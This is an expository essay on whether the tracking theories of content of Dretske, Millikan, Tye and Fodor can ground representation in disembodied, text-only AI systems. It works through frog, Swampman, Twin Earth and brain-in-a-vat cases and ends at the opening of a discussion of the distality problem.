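# Whether tracking theories of mental content can ground representation in disembodied AI systems

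## What mental content is and what it is to be cut off from the world

Mental content is what a thought, a perception or another state of mind is about, or how it represents things as being. Someone who thinks that the oak outside the window is losing its leaves has a thought about a tree, and a pencil drawing of the oak is a picture of a tree. A damp patch on the ceiling may look more like the oak than the drawing does, but it isn't about anything. So likeness alone can't make the thought or the drawing about a tree. Philosophers have instead tried to explain what makes them about a tree by looking at where they come from, how people or brains use them, and how they are causally connected to actual trees.

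Tracking theories of content build on those connections. They hold that an inner state represents something because it covaries with that thing (roughly, it occurs when the thing is there and not otherwise), or because it has the function of doing so. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Michael Tye developed the best-known versions, mostly with animals in mind. Animals have eyes and limbs, and their ancestors did better or worse depending on how well they kept track of food and danger. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no eyes, limbs or ancestors, and it learns mostly from text. Can its inner states be about trees, on a tracking theory? Philosophers already had a test case for minds without bodies, a brain kept alive in a vat and fed artificial signals, and it is tempting to apply verdicts about that brain to language models.

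### Content and error

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the thing that carries the content. A vehicle could be pencil lines, a pattern of firing in a brain, or a list of numbers in a computer. One could describe the pencil lines in a drawing of trees in full physical detail without mentioning trees.

Because representations have content, they can be evaluated in ways that the damp patch cannot. A belief can be true or false, and a perception can be accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives as examples the belief that Elvis is dead, which is true, and a mental image of George Washington in dreadlocks, which is inaccurate.

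A state misrepresents if it represents something as being so when it is not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joan glimpses a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Her belief is about a cat, and it is wrong. The simplest causal account of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't explain her mistake. Because a fox has now caused Joan's state, the account implies that the state represents something like "a cat or a small fox", which would make it correct. Every other error would likewise become a correct representation of something broader. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong would not be a representation at all, so for them an account of content must allow for mistakes like Joan's.

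### Intrinsic meaning and lent meaning

The drawing of the oak seems to get its meaning from people. On a view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pictures, signposts and words get their aboutness, traditionally called "intentionality", from the minds that produce them. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor say that sentences have only "derived" intentionality, which speakers confer, while human minds have "original" intentionality. Original intentionality is intrinsic, meaning that a mental state would have it even if nobody ever interpreted that state.

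An example in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) shows why people think of the meaning in computers as lent by their users. It starts with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people made for their own use. Someone then puts its text into a computer and adds a program that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with somebody, but the machine would still be a tool, and any meaning in its answers would be a by-product of what its users do with it.

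Dennett told this story to resist its moral. His own example is the coin tester in a vending machine in the United States, which enters a certain physical state when it receives a quarter and occasionally when it receives a worthless slug. Accepting a slug counts as an error only because the owners wanted a detector of quarters. The tester would also work in Panama, where the quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 were made from the same metal stock as American quarters and pass the same tests. If it turned up there by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing. But if the local drinks company picks it because it accepts balboas, the same physical state comes to mean that a balboa is present, and American quarters count as slugs.

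Fodor had dismissed such cases as irrelevant to minds because an artefact's meaning is only ever lent. Dennett replied that people are more elaborate coin testers, with natural selection in the designer's place, and that there is no deeper fact about what their states mean either. He counted Dretske among his opponents on this point and Millikan among his allies, so tracking theorists disagree about it. The disagreement matters for AI because people choose what a model's training will reward. If selection confers meaning regardless of who arranged it, training might give a model meaning that isn't lent, but it can't do so if purposes that come from people yield only lent meaning.

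The standard form of the problem for language models follows an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to more strings, never to a horse or a river. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same difficulty for systems that compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They also point out that a language model's output can't simply inherit its meaning from a human author, as a photocopy does, because the model mostly produces new sentences that have no such author. A reader may still supply a meaning, and a defender of intrinsic meaning has to exclude that possibility.

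### Content outside the head

Intrinsic meaning does not depend on interpreters, but it can depend on the system's surroundings. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly treat the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic meaning as independent of the distinction between internalism and externalism. According to content externalism, content depends partly on things outside the system, so two systems that are identical inside can represent different things.

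The usual argument for externalism comes from Hilary Putnam. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that duplicates Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet can tell XYZ from H2O. A woman on Earth says "water", and so does her double on Twin Earth. Putnam concludes that the woman refers to H2O and her double refers to XYZ, although they do not differ psychologically.

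According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended Putnam's conclusion about words to thoughts, and Burge argued that the social environment matters as much as the chemical one. In one of Burge's examples, a patient mistakenly believes he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis is a disease of the joints. His physical duplicate grew up among people who also use the word for muscle ailments, so the duplicate is not mistaken. Burge concluded that the two men have different thoughts.

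Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reply that a man who thinks arthritis can settle in a thigh never had the ordinary notion in the first place, and that he and his duplicate share a notion of their own. When experimental philosophers put cases of this sort to people, they got differing intuitions. Externalism is still the more popular position, and tracking theorists generally accept it, since they explain content by a state's relation to its surroundings or its past. If they are right, then no inspection of a brain or a network, however complete, could settle by itself what its states represent. (Putnam later applied similar reasoning to brains in vats.)

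### Four questions that people run together

Whether a given state has any content is a different question from which content it has, whether the system understands anything, and whether the system is conscious. People often mistake a claim about one of these for a claim about another.

Philosophers of content distinguish the representational status question, which is whether a state represents anything at all, from the content-determination question, which is what it represents. One might be confident that a state in Joan's visual system represents something and still be unsure whether it represents a cat, a small furry animal or a certain pattern of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers have tended to concentrate on the second question.

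Understanding is a further matter. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. A commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, and it would count against someone who had inferred understanding from correlation, but Coelho Mollo and Millière had claimed only that some states of language models are about things. (Whether a thermometer's states have content is a fair question too, and a different one.)

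A single sentence can slide from a claim about consciousness to one about knowledge. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of" and that their knowledge therefore starts and stops with words. Sentience is a matter of consciousness, but knowledge is not obviously so, and it takes an argument to show that a system without sentience also lacks knowledge. Chalmers himself asks a different question, what a system without senses could think. Thinking here includes judging and believing, so it requires more than having states with content.

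The one real connection between consciousness and content is the view, held by both Dretske and Tye, that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. This view makes their theories of content part of their theories of experience, but it does not imply that every state with content is an experience.

### How a language model is built

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Successive layers of learned arithmetic transform these vectors, using the tokens that came before, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. During pre-training, developers run the model on a huge amount of text. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's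 parameters, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, to make that token more probable in that context. As a result, words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. Post-training adjusts the same parameters further, using examples of instructions and good responses, people's preferences between answers, or checked results such as the correct solution to a problem. Many current systems also process images and sound, or act through software tools. A model trained only on text is the hardest case for the view that AI systems have states about the world.

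### Three senses of "cut off"

Such a model is in some sense cut off from the world. "Cut off" can refer to three different conditions, and a system can be in one without being in the others.

A text-only model has no limbs, but whether it has a sense depends on what counts as one. Chalmers identifies several elements in the ordinary notion of a sense: input from outside, a rich kind of experience, and a picture-like format of representation. Text provides input, but probably not the other two. For a tracking theory, only the input matters, because covariation requires some channel from the world but no particular format or accompanying experience.

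Having no causal route from the world at all is much more drastic. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and who would still affirm that he exists. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, whereas Chalmers's "pure thinker" has never had senses or imagery. An AI system without inputs or outputs would be an example of a pure thinker if it could think. Chalmers argues that such a being could do arithmetic, think "I exist" and frame abstract hypotheses about quantities that stand in lawful relations. It arguably could not think about water or Barack Obama, because thinking about them seems to require a connection with them.

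Text can causally connect a system without senses to the world. Chalmers compares language models with a "thinker/talker", a pure thinker that also receives and produces language. When it picks up the name "Obama", its use of the name traces back through many speakers and writers to the man. Two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids by "water", just as Putnam's speakers do. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models can think or refer, only that missing senses would not prevent it. But text causally connects them to the world whether or not they think. People, too, know of quarks and ancient cities only through books, instruments and other people's reports, though a text-only model depends on such intermediaries for everything.

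In a well-known thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never encountered a coconut, and most readers feel that its signals about coconuts mean nothing except to the castaways. Yet the octopus is causally connected to coconuts through the castaways, who saw them and wrote about them. If its signals lack intrinsic meaning, then, the reason can't be that this connection is missing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* treats direct contact through sensors and a representation's link with its referent as separate kinds of grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes this position as holding that the link with a referent does not require direct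 causal contact.

Finally, a system may have no history of selection in the world. A selection history is the evolution, learning or training that explains why a state or mechanism persists. On many tracking theories, this history gives the state its function, which is what it was selected to do and may fail to do. The standard example of a system without such a history is Swampman, a being that forms by chance as an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) compares Swampman to language models, which also did not evolve biologically, and concludes that any theory that bases content solely on evolutionary history will struggle to explain what these models represent. Some versions of these theories also allow learning to give states their functions, so the conclusion does not apply to them.

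Swampman has working eyes and hands, and light from real trees reaches him from his first moment, but he has no past. A brain that surgeons moved from an adult's skull to a vat last night has no sense organs or limbs, but it has a full human past, both evolutionary and personal. An accidental vat brain, which arose by chance and has always been alone in its vat, has no sense organs, limbs or evolutionary history, and its only causal contact is with whatever feeds it. A text-only language model also lacks sense organs and limbs, but it has a history of training and a long causal connection to the world through human writing. It is disputed whether that training selects for anything beyond patterns in text.

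## How Dretske, Millikan and Tye explain content

Whether a brain formed by chance or a model trained on text can represent trees depends on what a state must do, or must have done, to represent anything. Dretske, Millikan and Tye give different answers, and Dretske revised his more than once. A frog is a good test case for all of them. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, cells in its visual system fire and its tongue shoots out. It usually catches a fly, but it will also swallow pellets that someone flicks past it. The firing seems to represent food, or a fly, and the frog seems to be wrong about the pellet. A theory of content has to explain what gives the firing this content and makes the frog's response a mistake, without taking meaning for granted.

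### Information, which is never false

Smoke carries information about fire, and tracks in snow carry information about the animals that passed, whether or not anyone is there to read them. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske (1983) tries to explain the mind in terms of this kind of information. He starts from communication theory, which measures information by how far an event narrows down the possibilities. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. But engineers care about the average amount of information over many signals, while Dretske wanted to know what a single signal is about, which can't be averaged.

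His definition has two conditions. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

1. given r, together with whatever the receiver already knows (k), the probability that s is F is 1;
2. given k alone, that probability is less than 1.

In symbols, P(F | r, k) = 1 and P(F | k) < 1. These probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence. If two telephones always ring together by coincidence, the ringing of one carries no information about who is calling the other.

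Suppose the frog's detector fires 1,000 times, and that flies cause 900 of the firings and pellets cause 100. If these frequencies reflect the real probabilities in the pond, the probability of a fly given a firing is 0.9. Because this is less than 1, none of the firings carries the information that a fly is present, including the 900 that flies caused. Each firing does carry the information that a fly or a pellet is present, because the probability of that is 1. But this information is correct every time, so the frog with a pellet in its mouth has made no mistake.

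In a pond without pellets, the firing carries the information that a fly is present, but a fly is always present when the firing occurs. Whatever the ratio of flies to pellets, the firing never carries the information that a fly is present when none is. Dretske intended this result. He thought that false information was no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck, and he wanted information to be something one can get knowledge from.

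Dretske had three reasons for not allowing for error by lowering the required probability from 1 to, say, 0.9. First, a firing could then carry two pieces of information separately without carrying them together. If it makes it 0.91 probable that there is a fly and 0.91 probable that the thing is within reach, and these are independent, the probability of both is only about 0.83. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals. If the firing makes a certain pattern on the retina 0.91 probable, and the pattern makes a fly 0.91 probable, each link meets the threshold but the whole chain may not, although information passed on intact at each link should reach the end intact. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, so Dretske saw no reason to say that the person has the information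 that it is.

An obvious objection to Dretske's demand for probability 1 is that nothing in nature is certain. Dretske replied that probabilities make sense only against a background that we hold fixed, which he called the channel conditions. A voltmeter's spring could in principle go slack, but engineers don't count that possibility as noise when the meter is working. He admitted that the choice of background is partly pragmatic. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the summary, Suppes called the demand for probability 1 a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan.

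A theory that explains content by information also can't presuppose k, because what a receiver already knows is itself a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske had to remove k before using the definition in his theory of content. The remaining relation, which he called indication, holds when F is the case and the probability of F given the signal is 1 under the channel conditions.

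Dretske had already proposed an account of error based on information in his 1981 book. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless map-maker puts it in a desert. Dretske thought that learning gives inner states a similar role. A child sees birds and other things and, with correction, develops a state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that state has occurred without the information, and the child has a false belief.

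The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports Jerry Fodor's objection that there is no principled moment at which learning stops. If an aeroplane had passed overhead on the last day of the lessons, it would have set off the same state, so we could equally conclude that the child had learned to detect either birds or aeroplanes, rather than just birds. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "bird" would explain the content of the child's state by relying on an intention that already has content. Dretske needed a source of roles that did not depend on what anyone had in mind.

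### Functions, which an item can fail to perform

Biology offers one. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the selected-effects account, which most teleosemantic theorists favour, the difference lies in the past. Karen Neander's version from 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, comes to this. The function of an organ or other trait is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that:

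1. contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors; and
2. thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait.

Pumping helped ancestral animals to survive and thumping did not.

Because past items fix the function, a present item can have the function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. This holds even when most items of a type fail. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, and fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for. To attribute a function in this sense is only to say what past items of the type did that got them reproduced, and it doesn't imply that the gland or the sperm morally ought to succeed.

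Philosophers disagree about how much of a trait's past helps fix its function. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, so some theorists hold that only recent selection fixes a function. The selection also doesn't have to be genetic. Dretske appealed to conditioning and David Papineau to learning, while Millikan allowed for the selection of copied cultural items. Justin Garson has argued that functions require only that some items persist and others don't, in which case competition among connections in a single brain could produce them. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is its contribution to something the whole system does, regardless of the part's history. Critics reply that a part that stopped making its contribution would then have no function, and so could not malfunction.

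Dretske uses functions to explain how a state can misrepresent. Suppose the frog's ancestors lived where only flies set off the detector, and frogs with the detector left more offspring because it indicated flies. The detector then has the function of indicating flies. Today, flies cause 900 of 1,000 firings and pellets cause the other 100. Since a state represents what it has the function of indicating, the 100 firings caused by pellets represent a fly where there is none. The detector's history makes these firings errors, since the same present statistics left no room for error before the theory included functions.

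### Dretske on states that learning recruits

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske applied this idea to learning within one animal's life, and used it to explain how the content of a belief can make a difference to what the animal does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, sets out the theory in a form that comes to three conditions. An inner state C represents that s is F when:

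1. C indicated that s is F;
2. C came to cause some output M because it indicated this;
3. C thereby acquired the function of indicating that s is F.

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the theory with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on. A state of the rat's visual system indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no connection with bar-pressing. The food conditions the rat so that this state comes to cause bar-pressing. Conditioning has recruited the state because it indicates that the light is on, so indicating this is now the state's function.

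Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the triggering cause is a drop in temperature. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who wired the thermostat to the heating rather than the washing machine. In the rat, the structuring cause is learning, which connected the internal state to the rat's movements because of what the state indicated. He thought meaning could matter to behaviour in this way, even though nerve impulses move the muscles.

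The frog's snap is different because it evolved and doesn't have to be learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later accepted that unlearned states could represent, but still held that only learning produces content that explains an individual's behaviour. So the frog's signal may be about flies without being a belief. If a keeper taught the frog to turn towards a feeding tube whenever a lamp came on, the state that detected the lamp would be at least the beginnings of a belief.

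A state with a function can make mistakes later only if it made none during the recruiting period, because the first condition still requires indication with probability 1. If pellets had caused 100 of every 1,000 firings while the wiring took shape, the firing would never have indicated flies and couldn't have acquired the function of indicating them. Dretske relaxed this requirement by letting indication depend on local conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where animals don't press doorbells, even if they do elsewhere.

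Stich replied that localities have no sharp boundaries. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroys are harmless butterflies that look like monarchs. If one species of bird lives across a state with no viceroys at one end and many at the other, its inner state indicates a monarch at the first end but only a monarch or a viceroy at the second. Somewhere in the middle, there is no fact about which it indicates, and so no fact about whether a bird that avoids a rare viceroy is mistaken. A tolerant reader might see this as mere vagueness, but a theory that makes error depend on a probability of exactly 1 cannot easily allow for it.

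Ludwig's objections are about behaviour. By the time C has the function of indicating F, it already causes M, so only its earlier indicating, and not its function, can explain why it came to cause M. One could accept this and keep the theory of content. His point about the flexibility of belief is harder to set aside. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may sulk, shout, plot or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so there is no single output M that the belief could have been recruited to cause. Dretske could say that learning recruits the state for a role in combination with other states, but Ludwig argues that simple reinforcement then no longer explains how the recruiting works. The example of the rat and its bar therefore fits reflexes and habits better than it fits most human beliefs.

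### Evolved and acquired functions

Dretske gave a shorter formula in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995): a system represents a property F if and only if it has the function of indicating F. A system can therefore indicate many things that it does not represent. For example, a thermometer that stays below freezing for long spells may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but indicating sweater sales is not its function (McIntyre 1999, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*).

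A thermometer has its function because people gave it one. Dretske remarks in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It* that alcohol taken from a thermometer and bottled for medicinal use still expands with the heat but can no longer be wrong about the temperature. An animal's functions have to come from nature. On McIntyre's reading, nature supplies a function when indicating a property is useful to the system, the information is available for the system's further responses, and evolution selects the system for indicating that property. Learning can also supply natural functions.

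Dretske used the difference between evolution and learning to separate experience from thought. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains the distinction with a speedometer. The needle on an unmarked dial already varies lawfully with the car's speed, and adding numbers calibrates the dial so that a driver can act on it. Dretske called representations systemic when their functions are inherited, like the unmarked dial, and acquired when their functions are learned, like the markings. A toddler and an adult who look at a tree from the same spot have the same systemic representation, and so the same experience, but only the adult has learned to classify what she sees as a tree.

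On Dretske's view, a systemic representation is an experience only if it supplies information to something like learned, conceptual states. Early stages of vision may register sharp changes in brightness, but no one can learn to form beliefs directly from those states, so they don't count as experiences. The frog's signal has content because evolution gave it an indicating function, but whether the frog has an experience depends on whether the signal also meets this condition.

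Strictly, on this version, a state represents a property, and its causal context settles which object, if any, it represents as having that property. A speedometer that reads 50 represents whichever car it is in as doing 50. This matters for systems cut off from their surroundings, because, as McIntyre notes, a speedometer connected to no vehicle would still represent a speed. But a system with the wrong history represents nothing, however well it is connected. Dretske wrote of two physically indistinguishable brains with different histories that "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not".

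### Millikan's producers and consumers

For Dretske, a state has to have indicated something before it can acquire the function of doing so. Millikan starts from the other end, with what uses the state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her theory, a state R represents a condition C when:

1. R stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and selection or learning has designed the two to cooperate;
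2. R belongs to a set of related states that correspond to conditions in the world according to a systematic rule;
3. the correspondence between R and C under that rule is a Normal condition for the consumer to perform its function.

"Normal" conditions, with a capital N, are those that explain the consumer's success on the past occasions when it did something that helped it to survive and spread. They need not be usual, since those occasions may have been rare.

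The frog's visual system is the producer, and the machinery that aims and fires the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog, because earlier tongues kept frogs with such tongues in existence by doing this. When they succeeded, it was partly because the producer's signal coincided with food in front of the frog. So the signal means that there is frog food there now. (Other theorists would say it means a fly, or a small dark moving thing.) A pellet isn't food, so a frog that snaps at one has made a mistake.

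If only 50 firings in 1,000 led to a meal through most of the frog's ancestry, then on Dretske's strict notion of indication the firing never indicated food. On Millikan's theory it would still represent food, because only those 50 successes explain why the mechanism survived. Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Even if most eagle calls were responses to clouds and aeroplanes, the call would mean "eagle", because looking up does a monkey good only when there is an eagle. Such an error-prone system could well evolve, since missing an eagle can be fatal and a false alarm wastes only a glance at the sky.

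The systematic rule matters because it gives content to signals that no animal has sent before. When a honeybee's dance varies in length or direction, other bees vary how far or which way they fly. No earlier dance was exactly like one that points to a new patch of flowers, but the rule that made past dances useful determines which place the new one represents. Even a beaver's splash, which warns other beavers to dive, follows such a rule. It means danger here and now, so a splash at another time or place represents danger at that time and place.

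A consumer can be just one part of an animal, and it need not move a body. In Papineau's general scheme, a consumer responds to R with B in order to achieve some end E, and R represents the condition in which B would bring about E. The end can be quite specific. A desire for water has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless. The response can also be to produce another representation. For example, a visual mechanism that detects edges passes its results to a mechanism that assembles objects, and the edge detector's states are about edges because the second mechanism treats them in a way that suits edges. If this is right, the use that Millikan requires can take place entirely inside a system, provided that the later mechanisms have functions of their own.

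Interpreters have often taken Millikan to hold that the consumer alone fixes content. She rejects this reading, and in later work she gives the producer a larger role, arguing that states produced in the Normal way also carry natural information about their contents. Her notion of natural information is looser than Dretske's, so it does not require that a signal give what it indicates a probability of 1.

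### Functions for things without ancestors

A locksmith cuts a key for a lock that is the only one of its kind. No earlier key of that shape ever opened anything, so the selected-effects account as Neander states it gives the key no function. Yet it plainly has one, and if the locksmith's hand slips, the key will fail at it. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, covers such cases with a definition that has two branches. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if either:

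1. it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did; or
2. it is the product of a device that itself has the function of bringing about F, and that normally does so by producing items like this one.

Functions of the second sort are derived proper functions. The key gets its function from the locksmith's intention, which has the function of opening the lock. The mechanisms that produce bee dances, which do have ancestors, give the bee's unprecedented dance the function of sending bees to a particular patch.

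Millikan stresses that a device may produce something misshapen when it has to work in bad conditions. A botched key still has the function of opening the lock, even though it could never open it. Error is therefore possible even for an item that has no history and cannot do its job.

Like the key, the first machine of a new design can have derived functions from its first day, because of its makers' intentions. Later copies may also satisfy the first branch, if people keep making them because earlier ones worked. Having functions in either way does not show that any state inside the machine represents the world. For that, the state would need a producer, a consumer, and a function that depends on its corresponding to something. But on Millikan's theory, a machine's lack of biological ancestors is not in itself an obstacle to representation.

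### Tye and optimal conditions

Michael Tye's theory, in his books of 1995 and 2000, asks nothing about ancestors. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, quote his definition. A state S of a creature represents that P just in case, if optimal conditions obtained:

1. S would occur in the creature if and only if P were the case; and
2. S would occur because P was the case.

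Error then occurs when conditions are less than optimal. Suppose the frog's detector would fire only at small dark moving things in good light, but a ripple of shadow makes it fire at dusk. The firing represents a small dark moving thing, so at dusk it is wrong. But if the detector of a frog with healthy eyes would fire at pellets even in the best light, its firing doesn't covary with flies under optimal conditions, so it can't represent flies as opposed to pellets. For Tye, a frog that swallows a pellet in good light has seen correctly that something small and dark was moving, whereas for Millikan it has mistaken the pellet for food.

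The definition depends on what "optimal" means. If optimal conditions are those in which the state is correct, the definition is circular, since correctness is what it was meant to explain. If they are those in which the visual system does what it evolved to do, the definition again depends on evolutionary history. Fodor raised a further doubt about all theories of this type. Even if the firing covaries with small dark things in good light, in poor light it covaries with small dark things or shadows. A defender has to explain why its content in poor light should depend on what it would covary with in good light, and functions are one of the few available explanations.

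Tye, like Dretske, wanted a theory of content partly to explain experience, but a state can represent something without being an experience. Someone can see red, think about red, have a standing belief about red, or register red unconsciously at an early stage of vision. All four states represent red, but they don't all feel alike, and some don't feel like anything. So Tye added two conditions that a state must meet to be an experience, though not to have content. Its content must be poised to affect beliefs and desires, which excludes the unconscious state, and must be nonconceptual, which excludes the thought and the belief. Dretske has a condition on experience that corresponds to poise. As Bourget and Mendelovici describe it, the state must have the function of supplying information to conceptual systems.

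The philosopher Adam Pautz reports that Tye later moved from this view to a historical theory, which brings Tye closer to Dretske and Millikan.

### Fodor's theory without history

Fodor wanted to allow for error without relying on functions, optimal conditions or the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his theory, a state "X" means X if (1) it is a law that Xs cause "X"s; (2) anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round; and (3) this dependence holds at a single time, regardless of history. He called the relation asymmetric dependence. The frog's firing would mean a fly if breaking its link with flies would also break its link with pellets, but not the reverse. The frog probably does not meet this condition. If it can't tell the two apart, any change that stopped it from responding to pellets would also stop it from responding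 to flies, and the dependence would run both ways. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out another problem. An electrode could presumably set off the same cells even if flies could not, so this cause would not depend on flies. Critics also ask why such dependences should exist between physical causes unless the state already means one thing and not the other. The theory is still an attempt to ground content in causal laws alone, and if it is right, a system made yesterday could represent as much as one with a long ancestry.

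### What each theory requires

The theories differ in what they require of a state's present causes, its past and its use.

| Theory | Present causes | Past causes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske 1981, information | The signal must guarantee the condition, with probability 1 | None | None |
| Dretske 1988, learned states | Can be anything once the state has its function | The state indicated the condition while learning connected it to an output | The state must have come to control behaviour |
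| Dretske 1995, indicator functions | Can be anything for the property represented; context settles which object | Evolution or learning gave the system the function of indicating the property | Information must be available to the system; in experience, to conceptual states |
| Millikan | Can be anything, even if most occurrences are false | The correspondence explains the consumer's past successes, or the state derives its function from its producer | A consumer must have a function that depends on the correspondence |
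| Tye 1995 and 2000 | Under optimal conditions, the state would occur if and only if the condition held, and because it held | None, unless history defines "optimal" | None for content; in experience, the content must be poised to affect belief and desire |
| Fodor | Other causes must depend on the one that fixes content, and not the reverse | None | None |

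## What makes content determinate

On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because the firing in its visual system represents food. On Karen Neander's theory, the firing represents a small dark moving thing, so the frog has made no mistake. A theory could also establish that the firing represents something but leave open whether that is a fly, a meal or a moving speck. The firing's content would then be indeterminate, and there might be no fact about whether the frog was wrong.

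It is hard to make content determinate and still leave room for error. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents this as a dilemma for Dretske. If a state must correlate perfectly with its content while learning recruits it, the content is determinate, but hardly any state qualifies because real learners make mistakes throughout their training. If a weaker correlation is enough, learners can make mistakes, but too many things could be the content. The state that makes a bird peck correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and all of these correlate with the reward.

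### A fly, or a fly or a pellet

If flies cause 900 of the frog's 1,000 firings and pellets cause the rest, a firing makes "a fly or a pellet" more probable than "a fly". In general, for a state R and any two conditions A and B,

P(A or B | R) ≥ P(A | R).

A theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with best can never assign the content "fly" rather than "fly or pellet", which is known as the disjunction problem. Mendelovici and Bourget point out in *Naturalizing intentionality* that disjunctive contents are acceptable in themselves, since someone could have a concept that covers mice and rats. But the theory also assigns disjunctive contents to states that don't have them, such as Joan's belief that there is a cat.

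The detector's function excludes pellets from its content because no frog ever got a meal from one, so pellets don't help explain why the detector survived. But some disjunctions include only things that did feed frogs. If the frog's ancestors lived on three species of fly, the firing might represent "a fly of species 1, 2 or 3" rather than "a fly". The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that a list of species makes a poor causal explanation, because each catch helped through something the three species have in common. On this view, a frog makes no mistake when it catches a fourth species of fly that is new to the pond.

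### Flies, food and small dark moving things

Fodor's best-known objection to teleosemantics is about properties that always occur together. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Frogs that snapped at flies also snapped at small dark moving things, with the same benefit. We can then describe the function of the frog's visual detector as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things, and Fodor concluded that natural selection gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

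One reply is that selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. Frogs survived because their prey was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. But this doesn't rule out "small dark moving thing" as the content, because frogs found their food by responding to small dark moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate problem, which arises even if the properties sometimes occur separately. The full explanation of why selection favoured the detector includes every step from responding to small dark moving things, to catching them, to being nourished, to having offspring.

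Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, follows Neander in ordering the candidate contents by which things the frog tracks in order to track others. It tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Contents near the start of this series are "low" and those near the end are "high". Manolo Martínez has pointed out that low content makes the frog's representations accurate more often, while high content makes the accurate ones more useful to it. Suppose that all 1,000 firings occur when something small and dark is moving, that 900 of these things are flies, and that 850 of the flies are fit to eat. If the firing represents a small dark moving thing, it is true every time, but food is present in only 85 per cent of those cases. If it represents food, it is true only 850 times, but food is present every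 time it is true. The statistics alone give no reason to prefer either content.

### The fly, the light and the retina

Light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern makes the cell fire. The firing correlates with the fly, the light and the pattern, and usually correlates best with whatever is closest to it in the causal chain. The distality problem is to explain why the firing should represent the fly rather than the light or the pattern.

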